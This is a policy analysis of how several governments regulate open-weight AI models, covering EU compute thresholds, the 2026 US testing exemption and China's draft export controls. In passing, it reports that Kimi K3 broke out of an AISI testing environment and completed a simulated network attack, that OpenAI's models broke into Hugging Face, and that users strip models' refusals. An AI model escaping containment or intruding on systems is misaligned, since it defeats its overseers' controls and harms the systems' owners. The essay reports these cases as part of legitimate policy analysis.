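Critics object that a developer cannot report incidents it has no way of seeing. The AI Office evidently expects developers to try to detect them, since in its August requests it asked companies how they monitor their models after release.

Part of the duty is feasible. Developers have to track and report relevant information about serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Moonshot can monitor K3's use through its own API, ask hosting companies and business customers to report problems, and give researchers a contact address. It would still miss a criminal who runs K3 on rented chips. The AI Office also counts theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but this has little relevance once anyone can download them.

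The Commission's power to order a recall has a similar weakness, since it cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded.

People who remove a model's safeguards will rarely take on the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If nobody can estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. That is more than the estimated computing used to train Kimi K2, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount. The rule helps start-ups that adapt open models, but it makes no one newly responsible for most dangerous modifications.

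The Commission justifies the limit by saying the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies the developer should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards. On that reading, Moonshot should have tested K3 with its refusals removed before publishing the weights, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The objection is therefore largely right about what happens after release, which makes the duties before release more important. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This could warn officials about a coming open model more directly than NTIA's plan to watch closed models. But the developer does not have to wait for approval before publishing, so the warning helps only if the AI Office acts on it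 quickly.

### Small models below the threshold

Training compute is a rough guide to danger, for much the same reasons NTIA gave about model size. An efficient design can produce more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one trained with more compute, as the German trade site digital-magazin.de points out in *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Moonshot's training methods for K3 made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient, according to 华尔街见闻. A gain of that size would cut the training of a model from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

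The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission declare that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider test results and the number of users as well as compute. The duties apply as soon as it informs the developer, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

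This should work for an unusually efficient general-purpose model if officials notice it before release, but it will not work for many of the specialised biological tools that worried NTIA. The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and a model below the threshold has to match the capabilities or impact of the most advanced ones to be covered. A tool that can design proteins and do little else falls outside the rules, even if its designs are dangerous.

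Small image generators are also far below the threshold, but another part of the Act covers some of the harm they do. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. An app maker cannot avoid the ban by using an open-source licence, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover banned practices. The ban does little to stop someone from adapting an old image model at home, which remains mostly a matter for criminal law.

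A compute threshold will also cover some large models that are harmless. This burdens developers less than it would under a licensing scheme, because they have to test and report but can still publish. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, and Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model meant to compete with Chinese open-weight models. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder private, but its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, attributed the company's general caution about its best models to security and performance, not to European law.

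## Washington in 2026: bans considered, then an exemption from testing

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2026, its policy on open weights came mainly from an executive order, private meetings with companies and a testing framework that the White House did not publish. The order and some officials' remarks are public, but almost everything known about the bans officials considered and the exemption they settled on comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

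### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The full text is public as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review, which would work roughly as follows:

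1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
2. If it does, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

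The order does not mention open weights. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. Agencies therefore could not use it to ban open weights, though they kept their existing powers under other laws.

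Officials soon began restraining closed models without waiting for the framework. The export-control order against Anthropic came ten days after the signing. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

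In July, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the June order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction", according to Semafor. He was probably referring to ordinary open-source software rather than open models, because the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. Semafor also quoted an unnamed senior official who left open the possibility of separate action on Chinese open-source models.

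### Kimi K3 and the options officials discussed

That possibility became more serious when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 later in the month. The model rivalled leading American products and shook investors' confidence in the US lead, and anyone would soon be able to download it.

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, debated the response for weeks with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Scott Bessent, who heads the Treasury, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper relied on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, and five of them described the main options:

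- sanctions on Chinese developers of open models;
- a trade blacklist of those developers;
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

They also talked about limiting federal agencies to certain models and about new Commerce Department rules.

The administration had already considered some of these ideas in 2025. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered issuing an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, and using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

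Officials were reportedly considering action against particular Chinese developers and their models, not a ban on all open-weight models. Meta or Nvidia could have kept publishing theirs under any of the three main proposals. However, a severe version of these measures could have cut off American businesses from most of the best open models.

The options would also have had very different effects. The Entity List mainly controls what people may supply to a listed company, so it is poorly suited to restricting a file that the company gives away. A ban on cloud companies' dealings with model developers would still have let them host many downloaded models, since hosting public weights does not necessarily involve the developer. Kimi K3 is an exception, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The ban could therefore have kept K3 off the biggest American clouds while leaving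 more permissively licensed Chinese models available.

Limiting federal use was the least disruptive option, and the government may already have begun to do so. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that the administration had barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products and excluded the company from government contracts. If so, the restriction did not cover all Chinese models, since Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

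According to The Decoder, the administration backed away from the harsher options after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. President Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington in September may also have contributed, since industry officials did not expect tough measures before it.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Part of the pressure for sanctions came from an accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the accusation on X in July, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

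Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. According to The Straits Times, it is unclear how many the government thinks the company has. Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot was using about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, but that figure does not settle the accusation, which depends on which chips they were and how Alibaba obtained them.

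Both accusations concern theft or smuggling, and would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private and sold access to it. They would not apply to an open model whose developer had not stolen or smuggled anything. Someone could therefore support punishing Moonshot without wanting any limit on open weights, or think Moonshot did nothing wrong and still consider K3 too dangerous to publish.

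A ban on publishing weights would also do little to stop distillation, because the distiller could keep the resulting model private. Better detection of suspicious customers would address the problem more directly.

Publishing a model's weights makes theft harder to remedy. If a company sells access to a model built with stolen technology, sanctions might cut it off from its American customers. Once the weights are published, people can keep using them whatever happens to the company, and American businesses are among those who benefit. This is a reason to act before publication when the evidence of theft is strong, but only against that particular model.

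### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, three days before K3's weights became public, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Shepard (2026) points out that it does not mention China or Moonshot. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X.

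The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for routine work. They also argue that open weights create competition among cloud providers and chipmakers as well as developers, and stop customers from becoming locked into one supplier. The letter gives no figures for these economic claims, though the experience of companies such as Airbnb offers some support.

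On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them and altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI's announcement that its closed models had broken into Hugging Face made the second point timely. But the risk of closed models failing does not make it safe to publish an equally capable model.

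The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can withdraw, but released weights cannot be withdrawn and, as NTIA recognised in 2024, the evidence of harm may arrive after the release. It is unclear from the letter whether a laboratory test showing that a model can carry out an attack would count as a demonstrated harm.

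The signatories defend distillation, but they accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. This position would allow action against Moonshot if the accusation is true, while protecting American companies that use distillation lawfully.

Most of the original signatories had a clear commercial interest. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware people use to run open models, and Microsoft rents it out. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would pay more if cheap models disappeared. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits, but both have long campaigned for open software.

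OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, describes them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. By 3 August, Microsoft was reporting more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, had also signed. Anthropic declined to sign, and Amodei continued to call for mandatory testing.

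OpenAI signed the letter even though, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, it and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. A company could consistently hold that position and sign the letter, which opposes broad restrictions but largely does not address targeted ones. TechRadar called the letter vague enough to read in several ways. The 270 signatures are therefore good evidence that a blanket ban had very little support in the industry, but weak evidence that the industry agreed on what to do about Kimi K3.

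Besides the letter, the lobbying included meetings. Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before officials presented the testing framework, and Nvidia staff took part in meetings about it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and that it was mostly about money and market power.

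### What the August exemption covers

White House officials presented the framework to AI companies on Tuesday 4 August. An official had said publicly the day before that they had finished it by the deadline, but they did not release the text.

The fullest account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. They said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

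Reports differed on whose open models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026) described an exemption for American companies in the Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Chinese open-weight models would escape testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) did not distinguish between countries in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

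These accounts are compatible if Axios's sources described the definition correctly. A framework that covers only closed models leaves out every open model, wherever its developer is based, so the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg were each describing part of the same exemption. The exemption matters more for American developers, because Chinese ones were unlikely to volunteer their models for US government review anyway.

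The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, citing people familiar with the meeting. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply. But a more capable open model would still be exempt under the reported definition, so officials would have to change the framework or make a separate arrangement to review it.

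It is also unclear when a model counts as open. Every model's weights are private before release, and a developer can change its plans until then. Meta, for example, could finish a model in May without having decided whether to publish the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models voluntarily.

Despite the exemption, the government can still test open models in other ways, as CAISI had just done with Kimi K3. But American open developers are not covered by the new arrangement for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access.

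### The reasons officials gave

Cairncross gave the main on-the-record explanation at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role". He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours of being approved.

The second argument is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, but it does not explain the exemption. The framework was voluntary for everyone, so including open models would not have created a regulatory regime. Officials could have invited Nvidia to submit a model on the same terms as OpenAI.

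Support for American open models better explains the exemption. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. Without the exemption, open developers too might in practice have had to accept a delay of up to 30 days. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the excitement over Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

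These readings of the decision are plausible, but only the officials who made it know how much each consideration mattered. The White House has not published a document explaining the exemption. The June order does not discuss open weights, and the 2025 AI Action Plan gives general reasons for encouraging open models without explaining why they should be exempt from a cyber test that closed models are expected to take.

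In 2024, NTIA published its evidence, the alternatives it had rejected and an example of when it might change its mind, so critics could find weaknesses in its argument. The officials who made the 2026 decision had much more worrying evidence about cyber capabilities, including CAISI's finding that K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack, but they have not publicly explained how they weighed it.

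Officials said they kept the framework private for national security reasons and because it was still changing. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test itself but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because developers could train for published test questions, while the definition of a covered model would be of little use to an attacker. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

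### Disclosure in place of a ban

By November, officials were considering a much milder measure against Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and OSTP had discussed making American companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by Hindustan Times). The aim was to discourage use through a "name and shame" campaign, without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

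Disclosure would help customers who do not know what they are buying, as with Cursor's use of a Moonshot model. Companies could still decide whether the savings were worth the risk. Disclosure would do nothing about criminals, who would not reveal what software they use. The proposal mainly addresses dependence on Chinese models and trust in them, whereas fear of cyberattacks prompted the June order.

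On 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. A day earlier, Nvidia's board had announced that it would reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. People familiar with the matter said that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on the connection.

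Senior officials had spent part of the summer debating how to block some of the world's best open models, so calling the policy "clear" is an overstatement. The record is more consistent if the policy is to support American open models and discourage Chinese ones. Reuters reported that the administration supports American open models because open models give start-ups dependable, cheaper options, the same economic argument as in the Action Plan.

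### The bills in Congress

An executive-branch exemption could matter less if Congress passed a law of its own. As of early December, four proposals pointed in different directions:

| Proposal | Main measure | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | The Commerce Department promotes American open models | Encourages their use |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports for large developers | Adds duties for large open developers unless the final text exempts them |
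| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Could act as a licence for the most capable open releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harms | Could make publishing a powerful model much riskier for its developer |

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to encourage adoption. Evans also mentions guardrails to protect consumers, but the bill's main purpose is competition with China.

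Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the day before the industry letter. The bill would require audits and reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer draft whose definition of a frontier developer required gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that threshold remains, a volunteer group that publishes a model would have no duties under the law, while Meta would have much the same duties whether it published its weights or sold access to them.

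The other two are much stricter. The Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

None of these bans open weights as a class. But a regulator with the power to block models, like a mandatory test with a pass mark, would probably stop open releases more often than closed ones, because an open model can be run without its developer's filters and monitoring.

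The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would cover a model's unintended actions against third parties. A closed developer that discovers such behaviour can correct the model and limit further claims, but an open developer cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. It might therefore face claims for years unless the law said when responsibility passed to whoever runs or alters the model.

Industry lobbying continued on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

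### Testing only the models that can be withdrawn

Critics of the August exemption argue that it has the priorities backwards, because developers cannot fix or withdraw the exempted models after launch. Fortune adds that it covers the releases that most worry officials in Washington, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

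Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to want that. Hoefer regards limits on Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and government purchasing.

This answers the complaint about Chinese models well, but it does not work for American ones. A voluntary review could have included Nvidia, Meta and Reflection, because all three have reasons to want the government's goodwill, and Nvidia's staff were already taking part in the meetings.

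The framework covers only models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, so the explicit exemption makes a difference only when an open model reaches that level, which is when a test would be most useful. Defenders of the exemption could argue that American open models are well behind the best closed ones, so testing them would mostly confirm what officials already know. That was probably true in August, but the framework would not have covered weaker open models even without the exemption.

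Suppose Nvidia builds a model that can find serious flaws in banking software. Under the framework, if Nvidia plans to sell access, the government can examine the model for up to 30 days, and trusted partners can then use it to start repairing the software before the public launch. If Nvidia plans to publish the weights, the banks get no such head start, even though attackers will soon have the model without any filters or monitoring.

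The burden on small companies is a more serious objection to including open developers. OpenAI can handle secure facilities, access logs and a month's delay more easily than a small company can, and a voluntary process that everyone feels obliged to follow can start to resemble a licence. However, a developer able to train a model with frontier hacking ability is unlikely to be small. The government could also pay for the secure facilities, which would cost little compared with the computing power that the Action Plan promised to open developers.

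## Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and China

The governments of Britain, India, Japan and South Korea have not banned the publication of model weights, but most of them have said little about why. In Britain, a parliamentary committee considered a ban and explained why it opposed one. The Indian government gave only general reasons for light regulation, and the main Japanese and South Korean laws include no reasons for their treatment of open weights. China differs because its companies make most of the leading open models. Its government has let them publish, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would give officials a formal role in future releases.

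### Britain

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models in February 2024. The committee considered the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models a credible security risk, but thought banning them would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It wanted the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), to find ways to track models after release and to review whether developers could safely publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model.

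The committee also reasoned that British companies would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed models, and it asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy without favouring either kind. NTIA took a similar position five months later, though the committee said less about what evidence would justify a restriction.

The government did not propose a ban either. In its response that month to the consultation on its AI white paper, it acknowledged the benefits of open release and said it was interested in testing the most powerful models before they were released, including those that developers planned to publish.

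AISI can test models but cannot block their release. Its researchers have measured how far open models trail closed ones, and some helped write *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering dangerous material out of training data. AISI's results for Kimi K3 make the first half of the committee's argument weaker than it was in 2024. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network and broke out of one of AISI's testing environments. The second half has held up better, since a British ban would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing K3.

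### India, Japan and South Korea

India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They do not ban open weights or set up a licensing scheme for them. The ministry reasons about AI in general, saying that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that responsible innovation should usually take priority over "cautionary restraint". That preference would count against a blanket restriction, but it is not a judgement about how dangerous open models are.

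Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no special rules for open weights and no penalties for developers. It sets up a national AI strategy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. Legislators wanted to encourage research and the use of AI while managing its risks. The Act contains no explanation for the lack of open-weight rules, so it is not evidence that Japan considered and rejected a restriction.

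South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Act has no separate rule for open weights, and legislators gave no specific reason for leaving their publication unrestricted. The Act's computing threshold is ten times the European one. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is thought to have reached it, so the safety duties probably don't apply to any leading Chinese open model, including Kimi K3.

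In 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and supplied them with computing power. In January 2026, it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's government also wanted a national model but was less strict about starting from foreign weights. It partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3.

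### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek, but most of these measures concern the company's app and website, which send users' questions to servers in China. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them locally sends the company nothing. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence that governments are turning against open models, though people sometimes cite them that way.

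In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's services from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked them on work computers. South Korea's privacy regulator also had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app for about two months to address its handling of personal data. These measures did not prevent a South Korean company from building a product on DeepSeek's weights.

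In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products but explicitly exempted the open models if an organisation could inspect them and ran them without any contact with the company's servers. India's finance ministry told staff in January 2025 not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. The same week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

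These governments were worried about confidential data, which open weights help protect. The bans do not stop criminals from using the weights, and running a model locally does not remove flaws it learned in training.

### Why Beijing let developers publish

Chinese officials do not appear to have published anything like NTIA's review, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from speeches, regulations and the decisions themselves. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading this as an unconditional endorsement. Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan that predates large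 language models.

Webster, who researches Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests several benefits that may have persuaded Beijing to allow open release. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than many had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into products around the world, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Open release has also helped start-ups attract investors and staff. These companies have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, so they benefit when customers can run the models elsewhere. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Chinese leaders may welcome after years of US chip controls.

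This interpretation is based partly on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and is not an official account. It is plausible because it would explain why a government that normally insists on control tolerates a technology it cannot recall. The official reason is much vaguer. In October, in answers published by Xinhua, the commerce ministry said it wanted to support an open-source AI ecosystem and make AI a source of shared prosperity.

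Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is the more likely reason for Beijing to change its mind. Webster doubts the best-known theory, that dissidents could prompt a change by using open models to get around censorship, because people in China have to pass identity checks to reach a large audience online, the authorities monitor the platforms, and developers train political limits into the models. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars of hardware.

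Many of these protections work only inside China. They do not apply to someone who removes Kimi K3's safeguards and runs it on rented chips in Europe, so the Chinese government may reasonably see less danger in open release than foreign governments do.

A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version warns that open release can spread a model's flaws to the products built on it and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The committee treats these as risks to manage and does not propose banning open release.

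The Chinese government could have stopped companies from releasing open-weight models. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Webster's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in Transpacifica. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights later that month, and Webster infers that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is more convincing because officials had already discussed limits, though they may not have finished deciding what to do.

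### What the October draft covers

In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of controlled exports. Companies would be unable to export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence for the other 26.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the AI entries. The outright prohibitions include certain systems for generating malicious code, and models offered as services after training on China's "core data", a category of highly sensitive information. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they met specified benchmarks. So would the core technology of any large model that met one of three conditions:

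- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

A separate entry requires a licence for models offered as services after training on "important data", which is less sensitive than core data. The Straits Times combined the two entries, which made it appear that a 2-trillion-parameter model needed a licence only if its developer had trained it on important data. Akin and ChinaTalk treat them as separate. Their reading, which makes the controls considerably broader, is probably right because ChinaTalk worked through the draft regulations in detail.

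The parameter threshold matters most at present. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese models trained with the most compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold. Four models since mid-2024 have had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

These models are large but take relatively little compute to train because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. K3 uses just under 4%. Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what it used for Kimi K2, to reach 10^26 operations. A threshold based on compute alone would therefore miss China's best models. A developer could easily avoid a threshold based on parameters by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion.

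The top-ten condition could cover a model designed to avoid the other two, but it is vague. The ministries would accept rankings of overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and they do not say who would compile them. A model of modest ability could need a licence because it was popular, and a developer might not know whether its model qualified until the day of release.

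What a company has to do also depends on how it supplies a restricted model:

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
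| Weights published as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The second row may leave a loophole. Legal 500's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the ministry has not defined "lightweight version" in technical detail and warns companies not to rely on the label.

The rules in the fourth and fifth rows create an odd incentive to publish weights rather than sell them. A developer that wants to sell a restricted model's weights to one foreign bank must apply for a licence and may have to wait for it. If the developer publishes the same weights for everyone, including the bank, the licence is supposed to be automatic. American export law has a similar oddity, but a developer in the United States can generally publish without asking anyone, while a developer under the Chinese draft would have to file first.

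### Whether this is a blanket restriction

China's proposed AI export controls would leave most open models alone, so they are not a blanket restriction. The commerce ministry says the automatic licence would allow export essentially as soon as a company files. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds it unclear what this means in practice and thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

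The controls would come much closer to a blanket restriction if officials started reviewing applications individually. More models will also cross the thresholds, as ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. Beijing would then have a licensing system, based largely on model size, that covered most of the world's best open models, and it could tighten that system without designing a new one.

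The prohibited entries are stricter. According to Akin, the automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so they would not help a company publish a prohibited malicious-code system. Once something is public it falls outside the controls, but that does not necessarily make the original publication lawful. The final rules will need to settle this, because a general-purpose model that is good enough at hacking might arguably meet the definition of a prohibited system.

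### Security, trade or both

The ministry's main stated reason is security. It warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of the technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The ban on exporting malicious-code systems fits this reason well, as does a proposed ban in the biomedical part of the draft on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous. The biomedical ban controls the biological technique rather than a language model that might explain it.

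There is also strong evidence of an economic motive. The draft covers solar panels and gene therapies as well as AI, and Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that China has a growing edge in these industries. Akin notes that the catalogue is based on foreign-trade and technology-export law, not on China's regime for goods with military uses. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, published in the state-run Global Times, described the aim as protecting China's "economic and technological rights and interests".

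The interim rules also cover changes of ownership. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Under the new controls, a similar sale would need a licence even if the company had moved abroad, which protects a valuable asset but has little to do with preventing hacking.

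The exemption for online services is consistent with both motives, because a developer that keeps its weights at home can block suspicious customers and keep its technology from competitors. The automatic licence for open release is harder to explain, because publication gives the weights to attackers and competitors alike. Officials who wanted to prevent either kind of loss immediately would be very unlikely to make this exception.

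More likely, Beijing wants information and the option to act later. ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions of the catalogue for requiring registration while a draft was still out for comment. It thinks the government is collecting data before deciding what to license. The policy is probably both a security and a trade measure. Chinese leaders do not sharply separate the two. Xi, for example, said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

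### After the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 15 November without an immediate decision. Soon afterwards, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* defended the draft and repeated the promise of automatic licences for open releases. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note from the South Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the final scope as undecided. The registration requirement stays in force until the final catalogue replaces it.

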